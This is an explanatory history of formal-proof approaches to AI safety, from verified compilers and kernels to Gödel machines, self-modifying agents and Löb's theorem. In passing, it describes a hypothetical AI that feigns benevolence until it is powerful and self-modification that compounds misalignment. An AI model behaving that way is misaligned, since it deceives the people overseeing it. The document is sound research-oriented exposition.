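# The decline and revival of formal-guarantee approaches to AI safety, 2000 to 2026

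## What a mathematical proof can guarantee about a machine

Formal-guarantee approaches to AI safety are attempts to prove mathematically that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will stay within stated limits. In most other safety research, researchers train a system, test it and study how it behaves. The first proposals for such proofs date from around 2000. The approach lost support in the 2010s, when the researchers and funders who worried about advanced AI turned to experiments on machine learning. It returned in a new form between 2022 and 2024, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed it with a £59 million programme. ARIA changed the programme's direction in 2025 and 2026.

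People have used "formal" to describe several different projects, including theories of ideal reasoning, the verification of ordinary software and the verification of neural networks. Such work lost standing among people worried about advanced AI, but academic computer scientists kept proving properties of compilers and operating systems throughout. Their record best shows how useful a proof about a machine is and how much effort it takes.

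### Specifications, models and proofs

A *formal guarantee* is a mathematically proved statement about how a system behaves, true if the stated assumptions are true. The proof requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a lift, this could be "the motor never runs while the doors are open", whereas "the lift is safe" is too vague to prove. The proof also requires a model, a mathematical description of the system. For a system that acts on physical things, this includes a *world model*, which describes the surroundings and how the system's actions affect them.

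A proof is a chain of steps, each following by a fixed rule from the assumptions or earlier steps. *Formal verification* is the work of proving that the model meets the specification, usually with a computer checking each step. The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes or checks the result. People often write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean, Isabelle, HOL or Coq that checks them mechanically. Finding a proof can take years, but checking a finished one is routine. A *proof certificate* is any object that is similarly hard to find but easy to check.

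The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof's apparent guarantee to hold: the checking software, the hardware it runs on, the specification and the world model. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case within the model, but it doesn't cover any outside it.

### A lift that must never move with its doors open

One example is a lift controller that keeps track of two facts, whether the motor is on and whether the doors are open, which gives four states. The lift starts with the motor off and the doors closed, and the specification forbids only the state in which the motor is on and the doors are open. The model omits the floor number because it has no bearing on this. Five steps are possible.

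| Step | Condition for taking it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open the doors | motor off, doors closed | doors open |
| Close the doors | motor off, doors open | doors closed |
| Start | motor off, doors closed | motor on |
| Pass a floor | motor on | motor and doors stay as they are |
| Stop | motor on | motor off |

The proof uses induction, which means showing that the first state is acceptable and that no step leads from an acceptable state to a forbidden one. The first state is acceptable because the motor is off. The doors open and close only while the motor is off, and neither step turns it on. The motor starts only when the doors are closed, and starting it does not open them. Stopping turns the motor off. Passing a floor is the only step that relies on the current state being acceptable: the motor is on, so the doors must be closed, and passing a floor does not open them. The lift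 is therefore in an acceptable state after any number of steps. Mathematicians call a property that every step preserves an *invariant*.

Testing the lift for a year shows only how it behaved on that year's journeys, whereas the induction covers every sequence of steps, of any length. A patient tester could try everything in a system with four states, but a program with 300 yes-or-no variables has roughly 10^90 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Induction can cover them all without checking them one at a time. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) quotes engineers at Amazon Web Services who turned to formal methods because, in a system as large as theirs, events that a designer would consider one in a million happen every second.

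A lift that never moves would also meet the specification, so an engineer would normally add a second requirement, that the lift eventually answers each call. A more serious gap is that a real controller learns about the doors from a sensor, but the model uses a single entry for both the doors' position and the sensor's reading. It therefore assumes that the two always agree. If the sensor sticks at "closed" while the doors are open, the starting rule permits the motor to start, and the lift can move and injure a passenger who is stepping in. The proof is still correct, because it established only that if the reading always matches the doors' position, the lift never moves with them open.

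An engineer who suspects the sensor can model the doors and the sensor reading separately and add a sixth step in which the reading sticks. The induction then fails at the step that starts the motor, because the rule guarantees only that the sensor reads "closed", not that the doors are closed. This failure shows the engineer which assumption was missing. Adding a second sensor, and letting the motor start only when both read "closed", repairs the proof under the weaker assumption that at most one sensor is stuck at a time.

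The guarantee can also be numerical. If each sensor is stuck on one journey in 10,000 and the two fail independently, the danger arises on at most one journey in 100 million. But the failures would not be independent if a spilled drink could short both sensors, and the model still does not include a passenger who forces the doors apart between floors.

### A compiler, a kernel and two aircraft

A compiler translates the program a person writes into instructions a processor can run, and a faulty compiler can put errors into a faultless program. In 2009 Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, presented CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of the C language with a proof in Coq. The theorem concerns observable behaviour: whether the program ends, and what it reads and writes along the way. For every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B that involves no crash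 or other undefined operation:

If Comp(S) = OK(C) and S has behaviour B, then C has behaviour B.

Here Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepted S and produced C. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. The motionless lift satisfies its specification in a similar way.

The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, 76% of which are the correctness proof. By 2018 it had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the slides *Formal Verification of Compilers*. In Leroy's small set of benchmarks, the compiled code ran 12% slower than code from the widely used compiler GCC at its second optimisation level.

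The compiler uses a certificate when it decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers. To decide, it must colour a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. Leroy left the colouring program unverified and proved the correctness only of a simple checker, which inspects each colouring and halts compilation if it finds a clash. A bug in the colouring program can therefore stop the compiler but cannot make it produce wrong code. Later proposals for AI safety use the same arrangement, with an untrusted AI system in place of the colouring program.

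CompCert has also stood up to testing. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes researchers who attacked compilers with Csmith, a generator of random test programs. By early 2011 they had spent about six CPU-years on CompCert, and the version then under development was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. Leroy was nonetheless explicit about what users still had to trust:

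- the definitions of what C programs and PowerPC instructions mean
- the unverified parser, assembler and linker
- the tools that turned the verified description into a running compiler
- Coq itself

He worried least about Coq and thought the definitions perhaps the most delicate item.

The seL4 microkernel is a harder case. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undermine everything else. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that 8,700 lines of C, excluding the start-up code, behave as an abstract specification prescribes. They used refinement, which pairs each state of the C program with a state of the specification and shows that whenever the program takes a step, the specification allows a matching step that keeps the two paired. This is the lift argument on a much larger scale. Proving more than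 150 invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage.

The proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest spent on tools and research. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification then found another 144. The proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 team later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled binary preserved the meaning of the C code.

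DARPA, the US military's research agency, then tried such components in vehicles under hostile attack. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) worked on a hobbyist quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots. At the outset a "red team" of professional attackers had six weeks with the source code and documents, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could take over the quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines, by the count in DARPA's *HACMS*. Fisher and colleagues list what they proved:

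- memory safety, which rules out a large family of attacks
- the rejection of every malformed or unauthenticated message
- the eventual execution of every valid message that arrives

After another six weeks the red team had not broken in.

In the second phase, the mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for critical code and one for an ordinary Linux system with a camera application. The researchers made the attack easier by giving the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The red team destroyed the camera application but got no further. DARPA repeated the test with the Little Bird in the air and two test pilots aboard.

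These results are impressive, but the programme's managers acknowledged their limits. The attackers had no physical access, and everyone assumed the hardware was correct. The comparison with the original quadcopter also somewhat overstates the effect of the proofs, because the original had no security at all and the rebuilt one gained authentication and separate partitions as well as proofs. DARPA's page compares the certainty to that of mathematics and describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. Fisher and colleagues, writing for scientists, warn that formal methods are no magic wand and that the results hold only if the assumptions are true.

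The other limit is the amount of expert work that proofs require. Fisher and colleagues considered full verification of all software well beyond reach, and cited a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, cites HACMS to show that formal verification is possible in principle, but adds that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size.

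### The dispute over program verification, 1979 to 1988

Thirty years before seL4, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that nothing like it would exist. They argued that mathematicians grow confident in a theorem as they explain its proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others simplify, generalise and use it, with formal derivation playing almost no part. A program verification, they argued, cannot produce confidence because it runs to thousands of shallow lines that nobody will ever read or discuss.

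They also objected that translating an informal wish into a formal specification is itself an informal step. Real specifications are huge and odd. The payroll of the French National Railroad, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Since changing one line can wreck a program, they saw no reason to think that a proof would survive the next revision. They pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system.

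Readers wrote in at once. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), Pomerantz and Glazer each thanked the journal warmly. Pomerantz was grateful to learn why he need not look for proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied in the same journal that testing a program on a few inputs is like checking a theorem of geometry on a few drawings. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complained that De Millo and colleagues had contrasted sensible engineering with a view held only by the most naive advocates of verification, though he conceded that there had been "quite a few" of those.

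A verification researcher wrote the most detailed reply in the letters pages. He granted the point about informal wishes, writing that one can prove that a program meets its specification but "we have no way of proving what users want". On readability, he compared verifiers to compilers, which people trust without reading the machine code they produce. He also expected proofs to survive revisions to a program, because the proofs of unchanged subroutines carry over.

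CompCert and seL4 show that real systems can be verified, contrary to what De Millo and colleagues argued. Machine checking also addresses much of their worry about unread proofs, and informal reading is a weaker safeguard than they suggested. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes of published proofs that turned out to be wrong. It includes the mathematician Ralph Boas's estimate that perhaps half the proofs in the papers he handled as an editor were faulty, though most of the results were true. The record on updating proofs when code changes is mixed. Klein and colleagues found that small local changes to seL4 were easy to re-verify, but one new feature that touched less than 5% of the code took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

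In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that proving a program correct does not show that it will work as intended in the world. On 5 October 1960, for example, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack after detecting the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for. Smith argued that every program relies on a model that leaves out most of the world, yet its actions affect the world itself. A correctness proof can show that a program matches its specification, but both depend on the same model. The proof cannot show that the model fits the world, and Smith thought no theory of that fit existed.

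*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of safe AI), describes a valid proof in cryptography that did not guarantee security. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor very large numbers, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's proof was sound, but its model of the attacker did not include this ability.

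The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof could guarantee the performance of an actual machine. He reasoned that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a program running on a chip is a physical process, and claims about physical processes rest on observation.

A proof cannot make it certain that a machine will behave correctly, and the people who build verified systems now say so themselves. Klein and colleagues write that verification "can never be absolute". They accept the cynic's remark that such a proof shows only that the program has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They defend verification on practical grounds, because the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code and simpler to reason about, and because the proof rules out whole classes of error.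 Leroy likewise recommends that experts review his definitions of the two languages by hand, and that others test them, for "reasonable (but not formal) confidence".

So the social process that De Millo and colleagues described has survived, but people now use it to examine the specification instead of the proof. Ammann expects that once AI systems do most of the proving, trust will likewise depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to read carefully. These are short enough to read for a compiler, but it is much less clear whether anyone could write them for an AI system acting in the wider world.

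## The first proposals for provably safe AI, 2000 to 2013

A proof about a program applies only to the verified version, and adding a feature can require much more proof, as it did for seL4. Learning systems change continually, and some researchers expected future AI systems to rewrite their entire programs. The first proposals for provably safe AI were therefore attempts to preserve a guarantee while the system changed.

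### Agents that verify themselves again after learning

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), by Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory, deals with robots and software agents that keep learning after deployment. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or allow one to come to harm. Gordon considered the law too general to implement, so she required her agents to satisfy properties that a program could check, such as "Never delete a user's file".

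Each agent follows a plan, which is a finite set of states and rules for moving between them, much like the lift controller. A *model checker*, a program that searches every reachable state for a violation, verifies the plan before the agent goes into service. When the agent later learns something, it alters the plan and runs the model checker again. If the new plan violates a property, the model checker produces a counterexample, which helps the agent choose a different alteration or repair the plan. Gordon left the method of repair to future work.

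Her example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. The far rover collects samples and hands them to the second rover, which takes them to the lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. She checks that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting, and that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. Gordon remarks that most readers could not tell from the three small plans whether these properties hold, but her model checker confirmed that they do.

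Checking the agents again after they learn can take too long, because ten agents with ten states each have ten billion joint states, and agents in service may have to respond quickly. Gordon first proved in advance that some kinds of learning cannot break certain properties. For example, if the lander's transmitter fails and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, the new plan permits only action sequences that the old one already permitted. A property that held for all the old sequences still holds, so the agents can skip the check. For riskier changes, she wrote algorithms that recheck only part of the plan. One of them ran up to half a billion times faster than standard verification.

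This guarantee is modest but believable, because people choose the properties, the plans are small enough to search, and learning never changes the model checker. Three years later, Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland and Germany, proposed a machine that could rewrite even the part of itself that looks for proofs.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to build mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. "Useful" means that the rewrite raises expected utility, which Schmidhuber typically defines as

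u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each time step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life. E is the average over the ways the environment might respond, given the machine's current state and surroundings. The machine works as follows.

1. It starts with two programs that share its time. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs.
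2. The programmer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, the environment so far as anyone knows it, the rewards and costs, the rules of probability and the utility function. Because these cover the software, the machine can prove theorems about itself.
3. The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives each one running time in proportion to a probability assigned in advance. Only six instructions can alter a proof, and none of them can add a theorem that does not follow.
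4. One of these short programs proposes a rewrite and tries to prove the *target theorem*: that switching to the rewrite at a stated time gives a higher u than not switching.
5. If it succeeds and the stated time has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the rewrite, which can overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem is demanding because a machine that does not switch keeps searching, so the utility of not switching already includes any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is *globally optimal*, meaning that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting for another. The proof must also account for all the later rewrites that the first one would lead to. The machine may change its utility function, but only if the change has higher expected utility under the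 current one.

Some target theorems could be easy to prove. If a rewrite would double the speed of a subroutine and take almost no time to install, the machine can prove it worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly. Other useful rewrites will have no proof, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine does not make those rewrites. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, since people could not prove those rewrites useful either.

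The time the search takes is a much bigger problem. Schmidhuber proves that his searcher is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, but that factor is roughly one divided by the probability assigned to the program. For a program of 25 instructions, each drawn from a set of 16, the factor is 16^25, or about 10^30. Even if the program needed only one step, a computer performing a billion steps per second could take thousands of times the age of the universe to reach it.

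The Gödel machine is also not a safety proposal, because it maximises whatever reward the programmer wrote down. Schmidhuber mentions that if the greatest reward comes from repeating one action forever, the machine might delete most of its own software. The theorem guarantees that each rewrite serves the utility function, but not that the function is a good one.

### Yudkowsky's argument about ten thousand rewrites

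Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), applied similar reasoning to safety. He wanted to build what he called *Friendly AI*, meaning AI with benevolent motivations that stay the same as it improves itself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that such a system might need to make a million consecutive changes to its code without a catastrophe. They cited the Gödel machine as a "toy" system that suggested an approach.

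An example shows why this seemed to call for proof. Suppose that each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the system's goals, independently of the others, and that nobody can undo the damage. The chance that the goals survive n rewrites is then 0.999^n, which is 37% for 1,000 rewrites and about one in 22,000 for 10,000. For a 99% chance that they survive a million rewrites, the error rate would have to be about one in 100 million per rewrite. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low, because 95% confidence would require about 300 million trials without an error.

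In a 2005 mailing-list comment that MIRI later reprinted, Yudkowsky argued that proof avoids this multiplication. If the axioms are consistent, a machine-checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because "There are no independent sources of failure." His model was chip design, where a manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers choose the intermediate lemmas of a proof and a computer checks every step. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter he drafted in 2006, he suggested that an AI could both choose the lemmas and check the steps when it modified its own code. In December 2008 he wrote that "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" were part of the only way he could see to make AI Friendly.

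Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to prove what an AI system was trying to do, not that the world would turn out well. They compared the task to inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. An inspection could not show that Deep Blue would win, but it could show that the program searched for winning positions. They hoped for a similar proof about an AI system because its code runs on an almost perfectly predictable chip. If one tactic fails, the system can revise its beliefs and try another, but a system with corrupted goals would have no reason to restore the old ones.

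They also thought that, for most possible goals, an AI system would tend to keep the goals it had. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, and an AI system with good goals would likewise reject a rewrite of its code that made those goals worse. But this holds only if the system can correctly predict what the rewrite will do, and proof was supposed to provide that prediction.

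### From a sound proof to a safe system

Yudkowsky was right about long proofs, but safety depends on more than the proof. A system that proves each rewrite correct replaces thousands of separate risks with one shared risk that something in the trusted base is wrong. If that risk is 10%, the system has a 90% chance of staying safe through any number of rewrites, compared with 0.0045% with separate risks. But further proofs from the same assumptions cannot raise the chance above 90%, and if the specification is wrong, every successor will inherit the error.

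The risk is shared only while the assumptions stay the same. A system that enters new surroundings or installs new hardware needs a new world model, and each new assumption in that model could be wrong. Independent failures can therefore return, at a rate that depends on how often the system revises its model. A rapidly improving system would presumably revise it often.

Real machines also make physical errors. Schmidhuber accepted that on such hardware "there is no such thing as a certain theorem", only statements that are true with some probability. A very long proof is then slightly less reliable than a short one, though engineers can shrink the difference by checking the long proof on several machines. Löb's theorem creates a logical obstacle as well, because it prevents a system from proving in the obvious way that whatever its successor proves will be true.

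The arithmetic also overstates the risk of systems without proofs because it assumes a constant error rate, whereas a system could lower its error rate with each rewrite. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) sets a total error budget δ and allows the first change an error probability of δ/2, the second δ/4 and so on, so the sum never exceeds δ. With a budget of 0.1%, an endless series of changes would have at least a 99.9% chance of containing no error. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives the general requirement that the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite number while the system keeps accepting useful changes indefinitely.

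*SGM* (2025), short for "Statistical Gödel Machine", applies such a budget. The system adopts a change only when a statistical test shows that the new version beats the current one on a chosen objective, and the budget limits the chance of ever adopting one that does not. But the test is reliable only if its assumptions about how the samples were drawn are correct. As with proof, a wrong assumption can undermine every check that relies on it, and more checks of the same kind cannot remove that risk. The objective must also capture what people mean by safe.

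### Omohundro's case for proof and the critics' replies

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who also spoke at the Singularity Institute's conferences, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues drew on this work to argue that an AI system indifferent to people could destroy humanity by using energy they need to live. They added that an unsafe system might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful. If so, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety.

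The page *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), on Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems website, calls proof "the best current technique for guaranteeing system safety" and cites its successful use in safety-critical applications. The page also notes that each formal system adds specialised terms to simplify specifications and proofs in its own field. That weakens the analogy between those applications and AI, since nobody had developed such terms for harm to people in general.

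András Kornai's *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2012) reached a similar conclusion from safety engineering. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Kornai derived an acceptable level of risk from the standards of other engineering fields and argued that, of the available tools, only mathematical proof could achieve it. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky's approach had met with "considerable skepticism".

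Much of that scepticism appeared on internet forums. One critic thought it hopeless to prove anything about the long-term effects of superintelligent machines on humanity, and called the attempt "planet-scale social science". Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the theorem would concern the system's decisions, not their consequences. It might state that if the transistors work properly, the AI will always try to be Friendly. This is a fair reply, but it requires a precise definition of "try to be Friendly", including how the system learns about the world and identifies the things that matter in it.

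Others compared Friendliness with security. One commenter suggested that proofs about algorithms seem to fail less often than proofs about cryptography because people can test an algorithm and because "correct" is easier to define than "secure". Friendliness looked even harder to test and define than security.

There were also practical objections. Developers who took the time for proofs might lose to faster rivals. Reinforcement learning, a likely route to capable AI, lets a machine form its own internal structure, which is notoriously hard for people to understand. Some within MIRI agreed about where the technology was heading. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a participant explaining MIRI's work says that the fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", very different from a design that puts safety first.

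Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012. He argued that a powerful AI system built to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous even if its designers trusted their theory, because they might have missed a fatal error. He thought it safer to build AI as a tool that offers answers and lets people decide how to use them.

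MIRI conceded much of this in October 2013. It wrote that no system could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that the specification covers everything people care about or that the proof contains no mistake. It cited a digital signature scheme whose designers had published a faulty four-page proof of its security. It agreed that Friendliness was probably harder to specify than security, since doing so involves a lot of philosophy, at which people are "notoriously bad". It also did not expect anyone to verify a whole AGI, and said that perhaps only the top layer of control would be simple enough to verify.

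MIRI's staff said that they tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", although a reader later found that Yudkowsky had written "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008. Yet the staff ended the same statement's argument with a much bolder claim, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The statement's examples show that proofs add confidence and sometimes fail, but nothing in it supports "definitely". Supporting that claim would take something like the calculation about ten thousand rewrites, which assumes a constant rate of fatal errors and no chance of recovery.

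### A Gödel machine without proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a self-modifying system that drops the requirement to prove that a change is beneficial. They considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful to a coding agent, but one tuned for a particular setup may confuse the agent elsewhere. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

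It begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a new agent. Each new agent first attempts ten tasks, and the stronger agents then attempt more. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

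After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had learned to edit files more precisely and to make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

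Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only its latest working version, a bad change held back everything after it. In the full SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected them and ended that lineage.

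Because the system selected agents by benchmark score, part of the gain may have been specific to the benchmark tasks. The improvements carried over to other settings, but unevenly. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best one 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, but the agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

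Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to which agents will have good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) therefore judge an agent partly by the performance of its whole lineage. Schmidhuber is a co-author.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could do without proofs because its mistakes did little damage. It ran in a sandbox with time limits, the researchers monitored its changes, and a broken agent could be discarded without losing the archive. Yudkowsky's calculation, by contrast, concerned a system that could not recover from its first serious mistake. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make misalignment worse with each generation. One remedy they suggest is to give the system a part that it cannot modify and that can halt the rest.

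## The mathematics of agents that trust their successors, 2013 to 2016

If one part of a self-modifying system never changes, such as the program that checks its proofs, people can verify that part once, before they switch the system on. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at MIRI studied the harder case of a system that may replace every part of itself, including its proof checker. Such a system has to judge a successor that will then judge its own successors.

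*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) treated this as a problem about *tiling* agents. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It tiles if it would approve the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, so that the generations repeat like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to build a tiling agent from formal logic runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

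### Why the parent cannot check every action

The successor is supposed to be more capable than its parent, which limits what the parent can check. If the parent could work out what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called reasoning under this limit *Vingean reflection* in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The name refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict machines smarter than themselves. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that existing methods could verify that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general running an entire war would be a different problem, because it would have far more freedom to invent unexpected strategies.

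The parent therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor. A natural one is that the successor reasons the same way the parent does and acts only after proving that the action is safe.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ". Logicians can code proofs as whole numbers, so "T proves φ" is itself a statement about whole numbers that T can reason about. Inside T, they write that statement as □φ. Löb's theorem is:

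If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T proves φ itself. This is surprising because anyone who trusts T would accept this statement for every φ, including false ones.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ is true), and add to T the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But if T does not prove φ, then adding the new axiom to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The new axiom must then contradict T, so T proves φ.

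Suppose an agent's goal is for a certain file to survive, and it takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the file will survive if the agent takes that action. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "if the successor does b, the file survives".
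2. To approve the successor, the parent must conclude that the file really will survive if the successor does b.
3. It therefore needs to prove, for every b the successor might choose, that if T proves b safe, then b is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions that T already proves safe. The parent would have to find the safety proof for each action itself, which is the checking in advance that a smarter successor rules out.

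The parent cannot rule out that T is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a successor using one could prove that deleting the file preserves it. People who study T from outside may have good reasons to believe it is consistent, but the parent can reason only within T. The parent can still approve a successor whose every action it has checked, so the theorem blocks only the general trust that self-improvement needs.

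### A chain of weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to have the parent reason in a stronger theory than the successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ adds to T₀, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. Each theory has these axioms for the theory below it but not for itself, so Löb's theorem does not apply. If the axioms of T₀ are true, then so are those of every theory above it. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃.

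The drawback is that the designers must fix the number of generations at the start. To make the million changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues had imagined, a system would have to begin at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ or higher. An agent that has reached T₀ has no theory left in the chain for a successor to use. Beginning with all the theories combined does not help, because the first successor must then use one particular theory, and the countdown starts from there.

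Each generation also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, although the purpose was to build more capable agents. This would hardly affect everyday work, since the theories differ mostly in what they can prove about the soundness of other theories. But an agent needs to prove such things when it approves a successor.

### A reflection principle in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, turned this idea into computer-checked theorems in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar and collaborators had earlier defined inside HOL what it means for a statement to have a proof in HOL. This gives an outer copy of the logic, in which the researchers do their proofs, and an inner copy, which those proofs are about. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted theorems of the form "if inner HOL proves the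 copy of φ, then φ", which logicians call *reflection principles*.

The earlier work had shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every *model* of it, meaning every assignment of mathematical objects to its symbols that makes its axioms true. Fallenstein and Kumar added a method for building a particular model in which the inner copy of φ means the same as φ does outside. Their program, about 1,800 lines long, works through φ from its smallest parts upwards. At each stage it produces a theorem that the two meanings agree, which HOL4 checks.

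By Gödel's theorem, such a result needs an extra assumption, which here is that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size, larger than that of the whole numbers, that cannot be reached from smaller sets by taking all the subsets of one or by merging fewer than that many of them. Set theorists study such cardinals routinely, but the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove that any exist. Only the outer logic includes this assumption, so a stronger system is again used to justify trust in a weaker one. With n + 1 such cardinals, each larger than the last, the outer logic can justify trust in an inner logic that assumes n of them.

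Fallenstein and Kumar replaced n with a variable to avoid choosing it in advance. They describe an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The task is fairly easy if the replacement mechanism has to stay the same, because the mechanism requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement and checks that its own code is unchanged. People then need to verify the proof checker and its logic only once. If an update may also change the mechanism, each version must be able to reason about the next the way its own designers reasoned about it.

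Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The first version, v₀, installs a new version v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL that:

for every t, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar proved that whenever such a proof exists, the following is true in outer HOL:

for every t, L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

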